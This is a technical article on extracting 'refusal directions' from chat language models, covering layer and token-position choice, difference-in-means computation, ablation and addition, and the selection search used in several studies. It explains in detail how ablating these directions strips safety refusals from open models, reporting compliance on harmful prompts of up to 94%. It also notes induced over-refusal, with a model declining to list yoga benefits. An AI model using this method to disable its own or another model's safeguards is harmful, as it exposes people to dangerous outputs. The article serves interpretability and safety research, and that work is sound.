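# Choosing layers and token positions when extracting refusal directions

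## What a refusal direction is and what has to be chosen

A refusal direction is a vector in the internal activations of a chat language model. Removing it makes the model refuse fewer requests, and adding it makes the model refuse more. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, usually with a stock opening such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It is hard to tell from a model's weights what makes it answer or refuse. The refusal direction makes this easier to study because a researcher can compute it from a few hundred prompts and test it by removing it.

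In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported such a vector in each of the 13 open chat models they examined, with sizes from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the vector sharply reduced refusal rates, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests as well. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

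The vector can be extracted at any layer and token position. A model with 32 layers therefore has 32 versions of it at every token position, and researchers have to choose one.

### The residual stream and the chat template

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, fragments of words, punctuation or control markers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, typically thousands of numbers long, to which every layer adds its output. This is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token) and then passes through $L$ layers, each of which makes two additions:

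$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, takes only the vector at position $i$ as input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

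*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), a forum post in which the same team previewed the paper, gives a rough mental model of what the layers do, which the team had not measured. Early layers represent individual tokens, middle layers build more abstract features, and late layers use those features to choose an output token. If so, a feature like "should refuse" would appear partway through the layers.

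The token positions in a prompt include more than the user's request, because a chat model never receives that request on its own. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide explains that all causal language models, including chat-trained ones, continue a sequence of tokens. Software therefore has to flatten a conversation into one sequence, using a chat template that adds markers to show who is speaking. In the Llama 3 template, described in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the prompt always ends with a header announcing the assistant, and the model starts its reply from there. Line breaks are also part of the format.

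Between the last word of the request and the first word of the reply, a Llama-3 prompt thus has five tokens. Researchers count them backwards from the end:

| Position | Token | Function |
|---|---|---|
| -5 | end-of-turn marker | closes the user's message |
| -4 | header-opening marker | begins the label for the next speaker |
| -3 | the word "assistant" | names the next speaker |
| -2 | header-closing marker | ends the label |
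| -1 | a double line break | last token before the reply |

These are the post-instruction tokens. The last instruction token, which is the final token of the user's own request, sits one place further back.

The five tokens are the same in every such prompt, whatever the user asked. At the start of the first layer, position -5 holds only the embedding of the end-of-turn marker, so a harmful request and a harmless one are identical there. Any difference at these positions in later layers must have come from the earlier text through attention, which is part of the appeal of using them. Arditi and colleagues chose these positions to study how a model formulates its response, and most later work has had to decide whether to do the same.

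### Computing the direction, removing it and adding it

The usual recipe is difference-in-means. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream, and averaged each group separately. Writing $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)}$ for the harmful mean and $\boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)}$ for the harmless mean at layer $l$ and position $i$, the candidate direction is

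$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)} - \boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)}$$

Two interventions then test it. Directional ablation subtracts from an activation its component along the direction, using the unit-length version $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r}/\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$$

Activation addition simply adds the vector:

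$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

A two-dimensional example shows what ablation and addition do. Suppose the harmful prompts average (3, 1) and the harmless prompts average (1, 1). The difference is **r** = (2, 0), and its unit version is (1, 0). A new activation at (2.5, 4) has a component of 2.5 along this direction. Ablation removes that component and moves the activation to (0, 4), while addition adds **r** and moves it to (4.5, 4). Both leave the second coordinate at 4 because the two groups have the same average on it.

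The length of **r** affects addition but not ablation. If the difference had been (4, 0), ablation would still give (0, 4), but addition would give (6.5, 4). Two candidates that point the same way can therefore have the same effect when ablated and quite different effects when added.

Ablation also overshoots the harmless average. It moves both group means, (3, 1) and (1, 1), to (0, 1), so harmful and harmless prompts become indistinguishable along this axis, but at a value that was neither group's average. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a limitation, because harmless prompts carry some baseline amount of the direction and ablation removes that too. The paper also tests affine concept editing, proposed by Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), which removes the component and then adds back the harmless average. In the example, it sends (2.5, 4) to (1, 4).

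There are also two ways to add the direction. The *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* post induced refusal by setting the component to its average value on harmful prompts, which here moves (2.5, 4) to (3, 4). The paper that followed added the whole vector, which here would give (4.5, 4). People casually call both "adding the refusal direction", but there is no reason to expect exactly the same refusal rates from them.

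### Where to extract, where to intervene, where to read the effect

Papers on refusal often give a single layer number for a result. That number can be the layer where the researchers computed the direction, the layer where they changed the model's activations, or the layer where they measured the effect. These are separate choices, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

The extraction site is the layer and token position that the vector comes from. For Llama-3 8B, Arditi and colleagues chose layer 12 of 32 and position -5, which is the end-of-turn marker.

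The intervention site is where the vector is applied, and it differs between the paper's two experiments. Ablation acts at every layer and token position. Within each layer it acts both before attention and between attention and the MLP, which makes 64 subtractions per token in a 32-layer model. A direction extracted at layer 12 is therefore also removed at layer 3, and from the user's own words as well as the template. Addition acts at all token positions too, but only at the layer the vector came from.

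The asymmetry makes sense given the equations above. The residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added once stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, whereas a component removed once can come back when a later layer writes to it again. "Layer 12" refers to the extraction site in both experiments but to the intervention site in only one.

Affine concept editing works at a single layer even when the aim is to remove refusal. Siu and colleagues point out that choosing a direction and applying it are independent steps, so they mix methods, for instance by selecting a vector with one team's rule and applying it with another team's edit.

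Researchers then have to measure the effect. Arditi and colleagues did this in several ways. For their main results, they generated replies of up to 512 tokens, checked each for any of twelve stock refusal phrases, and separately used Llama Guard 2, a classifier model from Meta, to judge whether the reply was safe. The two checks can disagree. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one altered model explained that no such evidence exists, so its reply contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. Another opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer.

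Generating full replies for every candidate direction takes a lot of compute, so for the search they used a quicker measure, the refusal metric. This is the log-odds that the first reply token is one that typically opens a refusal, and the model produces those odds at position -1, after the last layer. For Llama-3, the only such token is "I". Siu and colleagues object that a reply beginning "I can do that!" would then look like a refusal. They instead measure the effect from activations inside the network, so their method also requires choosing which layers to measure.

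### Why the same vector can have two layer numbers

Layer numbers are also ambiguous, because one convention takes the residual stream at the start of a layer and another takes it at the end. The end of one layer is the start of the next, so the same vector gets two different numbers. For example, the original work on affine concept editing used layer outputs, while Arditi and colleagues used layer inputs, so a direction at layer 14 in the first convention is at layer 15 in the second. Siu and colleagues converted everything to the input convention before comparing methods.

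Layer numbers can also be off by one, because some counts start at 0 and others at 1. Arditi and colleagues use both in the same paper. Their equations number layers from 1, with the token embedding as $\mathbf{x}_i^{(1)}$, but their list of selected layers numbers them from 0, so "layer 12" for Llama-3 8B is $l = 13$ in the equations.

Software adds its own habits. In Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the list of hidden states opens with the output of the embeddings and continues with the output of each layer, so it has one more entry than the model has layers. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the documentation of a widely used interpretability library, numbers the first block 0 and gives separate names to the stream entering a block and the stream leaving it. (It also uses one name both for the stream after attention and for the output of attention alone.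 In the equations above those are two different vectors.)

For the Llama-3 8B direction, the conventions work out as follows:

| Convention | Layer number of the same vector |
|---|---|
| Start of layer, counting from 1 (equations of Arditi and colleagues) | 13 |
| Start of layer, counting from 0 (their reported results) | 12 |
| Entry in the hidden-states list of Hugging Face, counting from 0 | 12 |
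| Stream entering a block in TransformerLens | 12 |
| End of layer, counting from 1 | 12 |
| End of layer, counting from 0 | 11 |

One mistake shifts the reported layer by one, and the two extremes differ by two layers. These shifts matter because studies often disagree by only one layer.

### One vector out of many

Arditi and colleagues computed a direction at every layer and every post-instruction position, which gives 5 × 32 = 160 candidates for Llama-3 8B and 400 for the 80-layer Llama-3 70B. They scored the candidates on a small validation set and kept one per model. In their earlier preview post, the main recipe used only the last token, giving one candidate per layer, though they noted in a footnote that other positions near the end worked better for some models. The wider search changed the choice for Llama-3 8B, where the selected direction is at position -5. Siu and colleagues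 also start from five positions at every layer.

A few cells of this grid should give no direction. If "layer 0" means the start of the first layer, every post-instruction position there has the same embedding for both groups of prompts, so the difference of the means is zero apart from rounding error. Yet Siu and colleagues list layer 0 at position -4 as the choice for Gemma-2-27B-IT with ordinary ablation. The attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts whose answers a judge rated harmful) was 0.00, which is about what one would expect if the ablation removed nothing.

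Researchers who report one refusal direction have usually discarded more than a hundred other candidates, and they rarely say how close the next best ones came. This matters little for Arditi and colleagues' purpose, because one good vector is enough to show that such a direction exists. They called their paper an "existence proof", described their extraction method as "likely not optimal" and reliant on "several heuristics", and left how best to extract the direction to later work. They also declined to say what the vector represents, since it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

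The layer and token position of the selected vector can differ between studies of the same model. Siu and colleagues used the same two interventions on the same Llama-3 8B model, but with a different selection rule and a somewhat larger set of prompts. They selected the vector from the double line break at layer 11, instead of the one from the end-of-turn marker at layer 12 that was chosen under the original rule.

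## Which token positions to extract from

The two studies that chose different vectors for Llama-3 8B took them from opposite ends of the same five-token template, which looks like a minor difference. Researchers also extract from the end of the request, from an average over several tokens, and from the written reasoning of models that produce it. These larger changes may produce a vector that represents something other than refusal.

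### The tokens after the request

Many studies use only position -1. The model predicts the first word of its response from there, so anything that decides between answering and refusing has to reach that position by the last layer. Using one position also leaves only one candidate direction per layer. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for instance, the direction comes from last-token activations on 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, at three layers at 36%, 62.5% and 75% of the model's depth.

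The drawback of position -1 is that its activation also encodes the next word. Llama-3 8B usually opens a refusal with "I", but its openings to harmless requests vary. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing dialogue agents, reports that the most likely opening to a harmless request is "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26. In late layers, a difference of means at -1 may therefore mostly separate prompts by whether the model is about to write "I".

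Using all the post-instruction tokens, as Arditi and colleagues did, avoids guessing which one matters, but it makes the search bigger. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses 7 positions and 16 layers, or 112 candidates per model. Templates also differ between models, so position -3 can be a token with a different function in each. Llama-2's template has only a marker that closes the instruction, whereas Qwen2's closes the user's message and then names the assistant.

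In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose that refusal depends on tokens that carry no content because models come to base safety decisions on information gathered in the fixed template between the request and the reply. They call this "template-anchored safety alignment". They found it in a range of aligned models, whose attention shifted from the request to the template when the request was harmful. They also report promising results from detaching safety mechanisms from the template to make models less vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal). The value of extracting from these positions therefore probably depends on how developers train models, and could fall if training methods change.

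### The last token of the request

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared position -1 with the last instruction token. Attention gives the model access to the whole request at both positions, but only at -1 has it also processed the template. They began by removing the post-instruction tokens from the prompt and measuring how often three models refused requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful instructions:

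| Model | Refusal with post-instruction tokens | Refusal without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

These results suggest that a model may not form its refusal signal until it has read the template. The drop in refusals is large in Llama-3, but all three models still refused most of the requests without the template, so it cannot be the only source of refusal. Part of the drop may come from the prompt being unusual, since removing the template also removes the sign that the user has finished.

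Models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the usual difference-in-means vector between the two groups could represent harm, refusal or both. To distinguish harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues next looked for harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. For example, Llama-3 declined to answer a harmless question about how to "strangle options", a trading strategy.

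They then computed two cluster centres at each layer and position, one for refused harmful prompts and one for accepted harmless prompts, and scored each unusual prompt by which centre its activation $\mathbf{h}$ was closer to:

$$s = \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score means the prompt is closer to the refused harmful ones. If a position tracks harm, accepted harmful prompts should score above zero and refused harmless prompts below zero. If it tracks refusal, the signs should be reversed.

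At the last instruction token, the average scores mostly tracked whether the prompt was harmful in all three models, while at position -1 they tracked whether the model refused. That pattern appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2, so results at the same position can differ by layer. Zhao and colleagues also tested the two tokens before the last instruction token and the template tokens in between, but only the scores at the last instruction token tracked harmfulness for both kinds of prompt in all three models.

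Similarly, some jailbreaks made the activations at position -1 look like those of an accepted prompt, while the activations at the last instruction token still looked like those of a harmful one. Persuasive rewordings sometimes made the request look harmless at the last instruction token too.

### Two directions with opposite effects

Zhao and colleagues next used difference-in-means to compute a direction from each position. Both directions induced refusal when added to harmless prompts. On Llama-3, the direction from the last instruction token reached a 94% refusal rate at its best layer (9), and the one from position -1 reached 100% at its best layer (11). The direction from the last instruction token was much weaker in Llama-2 and Qwen2. The two directions were also quite different from each other. On Llama-2, for example, their average cosine similarity was only about 0.1 (identical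 directions would give 1). Anyone who judged candidates only by how well they induced refusal in Llama-3 would see little difference between them.

Zhao and colleagues used a reply-inversion test to tell the two apart by behaviour. After each request they added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No" usually signals refusal, but here it means that the request is harmless. A vector that makes a harmless request seem harmful should therefore change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while a vector that only makes refusal wording more likely should keep it at "No".

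Adding the direction from the last instruction token changed the answer to "Certainly". Adding the direction from position -1 generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting that direction tended to produce "Certainly". On harmful requests, subtracting the direction from the last instruction token made the model answer "No", but subtracting the one from position -1 did not. The two directions therefore had opposite effects on this task, although both cause refusal on ordinary prompts.

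The type of harm also mattered more at the last instruction token than at -1. In Qwen2, the direction that Zhao and colleagues extracted at the last instruction token from prompts about hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions from other categories, compared with 0.89 at -1. Researchers who extract from the last instruction token therefore have to choose their harmful prompts more carefully.

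These results suggest that changing the token position can change which concept a direction measures, even with the same prompts and formula.

### What else differed between the positions

The reply-inversion test varied both the extraction site and the intervention site. Zhao and colleagues added the direction from the last instruction token only to the tokens before the appended question. The direction from position -1 had almost no effect there, so they added it to every input token, including the template tokens just before the answer, where it could push the model towards "No" regardless of how the model had classified the request. The opposite effects might therefore come partly from the intervention site.

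In another experiment, they avoided this problem by extracting directions at several positions and applying each one to the same tokens, before the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama-3, the direction from the last instruction token changed the most answers. This is better evidence that the extraction position matters, although it shows only a difference in strength, not a reversal.

The clustering test needed harmful prompts that the models accepted, but with the full template, the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore also drew on Sorry-Bench, a broader benchmark. For the last instruction token, they could find accepted prompts more easily by removing the template. The model presumably refuses some of these prompts in normal use, so it would not be surprising to find them near the refused harmful cluster.

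The wording of the prompts could also affect the result. The template tokens are the same in every prompt, but the last instruction token might be a word in one and a question mark in another. So even at the start of the first layer, the difference of means at that position depends on which tokens the two groups of prompts end with. Most of the refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set of innocent requests that contain alarming words, and other XSTest prompts helped define the accepted harmless cluster. Some of the similarity may reflect shared phrasing and punctuation.

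Layer choice is less of a concern for the clustering result, because Zhao and colleagues plotted it at every layer. When they compared more token positions, however, they averaged over layers 9 to 20 because steering worked best in the middle layers. They chose that range after seeing the steering results for these models, though they also published the results for every layer. The 94% and 100% refusal rates each come from the best of many layers.

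It is also unclear whether the last instruction token tracks harmfulness in general. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that averages the clustering score at that token over all layers. On Qwen2 it caught 75% of the persuasive jailbreaks, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. But on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user messages, the Qwen2 and Llama-3 versions caught only about a third of the unsafe messages, while Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low detection rates to the narrow range of prompts used to form their clusters, but a general measure of harm should depend less on those prompts.

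There is fairly good evidence that the two positions give vectors with different effects, but weaker evidence that one vector cleanly represents harm and the other refusal. Zhao and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof and accept that models may interleave harm and refusal. They tested only three models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Averaging over several tokens

A study can also average the activations over several positions before taking the difference of means. This gives one candidate per layer and may reduce noise. If every prompt has the same set of positions $P$, as with a chat template, the result is simply the average of the separate candidates:

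$$\bar{\mathbf{r}}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \mathbf{r}_i^{(l)}$$

Longer vectors have more influence on this average. If one position gives (4, 0) and another gives (0, 1), their average is (2, 0.5), which points almost entirely along the first axis. Ablating that direction would change an activation of (0, 1) to about (-0.24, 0.94), leaving nearly all of the second position's component in place. If the positions represent different concepts, the average can barely reflect one of them.

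When texts vary in length, a researcher can average the activations within each text and then average the results, which gives every text equal weight, or average over all the tokens at once, which gives longer texts more weight.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought between the prompt and the answer. Position -1 in an ordinary chat model therefore has two counterparts, the end of the prompt and the marker that closes the reasoning just before the answer. They may be thousands of tokens apart.

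The first word after the prompt is also a weaker sign of whether the model will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) measures how strongly each layer predicts typical opening words. In the deep layers of a reasoning model, "Okay" and "Alright" rose towards the top of the predictions whether or not the eventual answer was harmful. A refusal metric based on this word would therefore miss much of what it is meant to measure.

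A reasoning model's chain of thought affects whether it refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain, then scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average standard deviation of these scores was 0.212 for answers to the same prompt, but 0.108 for answers that also shared a chain of thought. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003.

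On prompts where the chain of thought made the biggest difference, the outcome was often settled by the end of the DeepSeek model's first sentence. On one prompt about identity theft, an opening sentence containing "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" led to an average score of 0.98, while one containing "someone is asking me how to" led to 0.00. With GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually, so a position early in the reasoning might suit the DeepSeek model but not GPT-OSS-20B.

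Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a linear classifier on final-token activations to predict refusal, then applied it to every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high and then dropped sharply at the marker that closes the reasoning. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. A direction averaged over the whole chain of thought would come mainly from tokens where that chance was high, whereas one extracted at the closing marker would come from after the drop.

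However, the high stretch may not be a plan to refuse. Yin and colleagues took their refusal examples from AdvBench and their other examples from ordinary conversations, so the classifier could have learned to detect harmful subject matter as well as refusal. By analogy with the results of Zhao and colleagues, it might respond to harm in the middle of the reasoning and to refusal at the end. The evidence that the end matters is stronger. Yin and colleagues disabled about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the refusal score at the end, and this cut the attack success rate to below 10%.

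Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, compared directions from the two ends of the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful prompts, all of which the model normally refused. In each case they subtracted a direction at one layer and all token positions, and they tried many layers:

| Where the direction came from | What happened to the reasoning | Highest compliance rate |
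|---|---|---|
| End of the instruction | kept fixed | 39% |
| End of the reasoning | kept fixed | 43% |
| End of the instruction | removed | 70% |
| End of the instruction | regenerated under steering | 94% |

The four-point gap between the two positions is too small to show that either is better. With 100 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, even before allowing for the choice of the best layer. The team's automatic judge also missed 16% of the refusals in a check against 50 hand-labelled replies.

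How the reasoning was handled mattered much more than the extraction position, since compliance ranged from 39% to 94% with the same position. When Yang and colleagues stopped steering but kept the reasoning that the steered model had written, compliance was 48%, so the text alone accounted for part of the effect. These results all come from one model.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four models, and compared an average over the template tokens at the end of the prompt with an average over the entire chain of thought. They ablated each direction and measured the effect on 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, and on the full test set of 487 prompts. Each cell gives the result for the end of the prompt first, followed by the result for the chain of thought:

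| Model | Layer chosen | Mean compliance score, 24 prompts | Refusal rate, 487 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15 / 23 | 0.294 / 0.888 | 10.1% / 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17 / 21 | 0.819 / 0.713 | 4.1% / 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 / 23 | 0.604 / 0.498 | 8.5% / 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 / 19 | 0.562 / 0.519 | 7.0% / 3.5% |

Ablating the direction extracted at the end of the prompt gave higher compliance on the 24 prompts in three of the four models, but ablating the one extracted from the chain of thought left fewer refusals on the full test set in all four. The DeepSeek Llama model is the only one where the same position did much better on both measures. The scores also count unfinished replies as zero. After ablation of the end-of-prompt direction, about 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's generations on the 24 prompts did not finish, and those that did must have averaged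 over 0.9.

This comparison, too, changed more than the position. In every model, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose a later layer for the chain of thought than for the end of the prompt, and they picked the layers by testing them on part of the held-out test set. They also labelled the data differently, using prompts that the model refused or answered in at least 80% of its replies for the end of the prompt, and individual chains that led to the same outcome every time for the chain of thought.

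A model writes different words when it is heading towards refusal, so averaging over the reasoning also captures these differences in wording. The cosine similarity between the two directions was generally low. This may be because they measure different things, but the different words and labels could also lower it.

The two teams' results are hard to combine, even for the DeepSeek Llama model, which both tested. Yang and colleagues reached 94% compliance with a direction from the end of the instruction when they let the model write new reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues used the end of the prompt and got a mean score of only 0.294 on their 24 prompts. One team used a single token and subtracted the direction at one layer, while the other averaged several tokens and ablated the direction at every layer. The teams also used different prompts and judges.

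### What to decide before looking at any scores

Researchers should first decide what they want the direction to represent, because a high score for inducing refusal does not show what the direction represents. The post-instruction tokens are the natural place to start for studying how a chat model forms its reply. The last instruction token is better for studying how the model interprets the request, but the harmful and harmless prompts should then end in similar tokens and cover a broad range of topics. In either case, researchers need some harmful prompts that the model accepts and some harmless ones that it refuses.

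Researchers should list the exact tokens they will use, giving each one's function as well as its position number, and say which position is the main one. If they plan to average over positions, they should fix which positions to include and how to weight them. If they want to compare positions, they should use the same prompts, layer-selection rule and intervention site for each. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the position.

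Researchers extracting a refusal direction from a reasoning model also have to decide whether to keep the reasoning fixed, remove it, or let the model rewrite it. They also have to decide whether to label examples by prompt or by individual chain of thought.

It also helps to choose one fixed site in advance and report its result alongside the result from the site the search selects. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* does something similar, reporting results both at each model's own site and at layer 11, position -2. A fixed site avoids the bias of picking the best score, as long as nobody used those same scores to choose it.

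## Scoring every candidate by ablation and addition

To pick one vector from the candidate grid, Arditi and colleagues tested the effects of both removing and adding each candidate. Later work often copies or adapts this search.

### The procedure

Besides the 128 training prompts of each kind, Arditi and colleagues set aside 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts for validation. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and similar collections, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. The search runs as follows:

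1. Compute the difference-in-means vector from the training prompts at every layer and every post-instruction token.
2. Ablate each vector while the model reads the harmful validation prompts, and average the refusal metric. This is the bypass score.
3. Add each vector at its own layer while the model reads the harmless validation prompts, and average the refusal metric. This is the induce score.
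4. Ablate each vector while the model reads the harmless validation prompts, and measure how far the next-token probabilities move from their normal values. This is the KL score.
5. Discard every candidate that fails any of three conditions: an induce score above 0, a KL score below 0.1, and a layer number below 0.8 of the model's depth.
6. Keep the remaining candidate with the lowest bypass score.

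In symbols, for a model with $L$ layers:

$$(i^*, l^*) = \arg\min_{(i,\,l)} \ \mathrm{bypass}\big(\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{induce} > 0, \quad \mathrm{KL} < 0.1, \quad l < 0.8L$$

The procedure ranks candidates only by their bypass score. The other conditions are pass or fail, so a vector with an induce score of 7 has no advantage over one with 0.5. The procedure therefore selects the vector that best removes refusal, provided it can also induce some. Someone who mainly wanted to induce refusal could reasonably rank by the induce score instead, and might get a different vector from the same candidates.

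Scoring each candidate takes 96 runs of the model, 32 for each score. Llama-3 8B has 160 candidates, which require 15,360 runs in total, but each run stops once the model has computed its probabilities for the first reply token. Computing the bypass and induce scores from full replies would require generating 10,240 replies, or up to 5.2 million tokens at 512 tokens each, and then judging every reply.

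### The refusal metric

For each model, Arditi and colleagues choose a small set $R$ of tokens that typically open its refusals. If $p_t$ is the probability that the reply starts with token $t$, the probability of a refusal opening is

$$P = \sum_{t \in R} p_t$$

and the refusal metric is the log-odds of $P$:

$$m = \log\frac{P}{1-P} = \log\sum_{t \in R} p_t - \log\sum_{t \notin R} p_t$$

A score of 0 means a refusal opening is as likely as not. A score of $m$ corresponds to a probability of $P = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, so a score of 2 corresponds to 0.88 and a score of -5 to 0.007.

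Log-odds spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. For instance, when a probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99, its log-odds fall from 6.9 to 4.6. Ranking the candidates requires this spread because many of them may bring the probability of a refusal opening close to zero.

### Why there are three filters

A low bypass score means that the model no longer starts its replies with certain words. This can happen for reasons that have little to do with refusal, and the filters are meant to exclude the most likely ones.

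The KL filter excludes vectors whose removal damages the model. A model that opens its replies with nonsense no longer opens them with "I", so it would get an excellent bypass score. The filter uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the first-token probabilities $p$ before ablation and $q$ after it, this is

$$D(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

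The KL divergence is zero if ablation changes nothing. If the model were equally likely to start a harmless reply with either of two words, ablation would reach the limit of 0.1 by changing the split from 50:50 to about 71:29. A candidate can therefore pass while noticeably changing how harmless replies begin.

The KL score also measures only the first token of the reply, so a candidate could pass and still make the rest of the reply worse. This matters more when the reply depends on long reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablating refusal directions in reasoning models typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by a relative 5 to 30%. They had not selected those directions with this procedure, so the losses are not evidence that the filter fails, but a check on one token would be a poor way to detect them.

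The induce filter excludes vectors that do not cause refusal when added, even though the model may need them to refuse. A candidate passes if adding it raises the average log-odds on harmless prompts above zero. The filter should also exclude the all-zero candidates from the start of the first layer, because adding zeros leaves harmless prompts at their usual low scores.

The depth limit is meant to exclude directions that control a particular word rather than the decision to refuse. After the last layer, the model gives each token $t$ a score that is roughly the dot product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector $\mathbf{u}_t$. Directions from late layers can lie close to these vectors. If a candidate pointed along the vector for "I", ablating it would keep the model from starting with "I", but the model could still refuse by starting with "Unfortunately".

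Neither of the other filters would reliably exclude such a vector. Adding it would make "I" more likely on harmless prompts, which raises the induce score. Ablating it would barely affect harmless replies that start with other words, so the KL score would stay low. Arditi and colleagues wanted a higher-level feature than a single word, so they left out the last fifth of the layers. This is a rough safeguard, since a direction from a layer just below the cutoff could also mostly control a single word. Comparing each candidate with the vectors for the refusal tokens would be a more direct check.

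### The result for Llama-3 8B

For Llama-3 8B, the depth limit is 0.8 × 32 = 25.6. Layers 0 to 25 are therefore allowed, which leaves 130 of the 160 candidates. The winner is the vector from position -5 at layer 12:

| Score | Value | Condition | What the value corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | -9.715 | lowest of those that pass | a refusal opening with probability 0.00006 on harmful prompts |
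| Induce | 7.681 | above 0 | a refusal opening with probability 0.9995 on harmless prompts |
| KL | 0.064 | below 0.1 | a 50:50 choice of first word becoming about 67:33 |

The probabilities in the last column are exact only if every prompt has the average score. The vector easily meets the depth and induce limits, and its KL score is about two-thirds of the maximum.

A map of the scores for every layer and token position shows more than the winner's scores alone, including whether a site has neighbours that score about as well. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the procedure to 14 languages and published such maps for Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B. One map shows the refusal metric after ablation and another shows the KL divergence, with the selected site highlighted. The selected sites combine a large drop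 in the refusal metric with a fairly low KL divergence.

Wang and colleagues also compared the selected English vector for Llama-3.1 8B with two other candidates from its grid. They measured the refusal rate and the scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and ARC-Challenge (school science):

| Vector ablated | Refusal rate | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 68.5 | 52.4 |
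| Selected vector | 0.02 | 68.0 | 52.5 |
| Candidate from layer 12 | 1.00 | 65.8 | 49.6 |
| Candidate from layer 3 | 0.55 | 66.0 | 32.8 |

Ablating the layer 12 candidate removed no refusals but lowered the model's score by nearly three points on each benchmark. Ablating the layer 3 candidate removed under half of the refusals and lowered the score by almost 20 points on ARC-Challenge but only 2.5 on MMLU, so testing on a single benchmark can miss much of the damage.

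Wang and colleagues credit the result to both the KL filter and the ranking by refusal score. The comparison supports the ranking, since both alternatives left far more refusals than the selected vector and would probably have lost on bypass score alone. It doesn't test the KL filter, which would require a candidate that removes refusal well but has a high KL score. The two alternatives are also a small sample of the grid.

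### Where the thresholds nearly changed the choice

Some of the vectors that Arditi and colleagues selected for other models only just passed:

| Model | Value of the selected vector | Condition | What would have excluded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | induce score 0.126 | above 0 | a fall of about 4 in the log-odds of one prompt |
| Llama-2 13B | KL score 0.092 | below 0.1 | a rise of about 0.26 in the KL divergence of one prompt |
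| Qwen 72B | layer 62 of 80 | below 64 | a depth limit of 0.75 instead of 0.8 |

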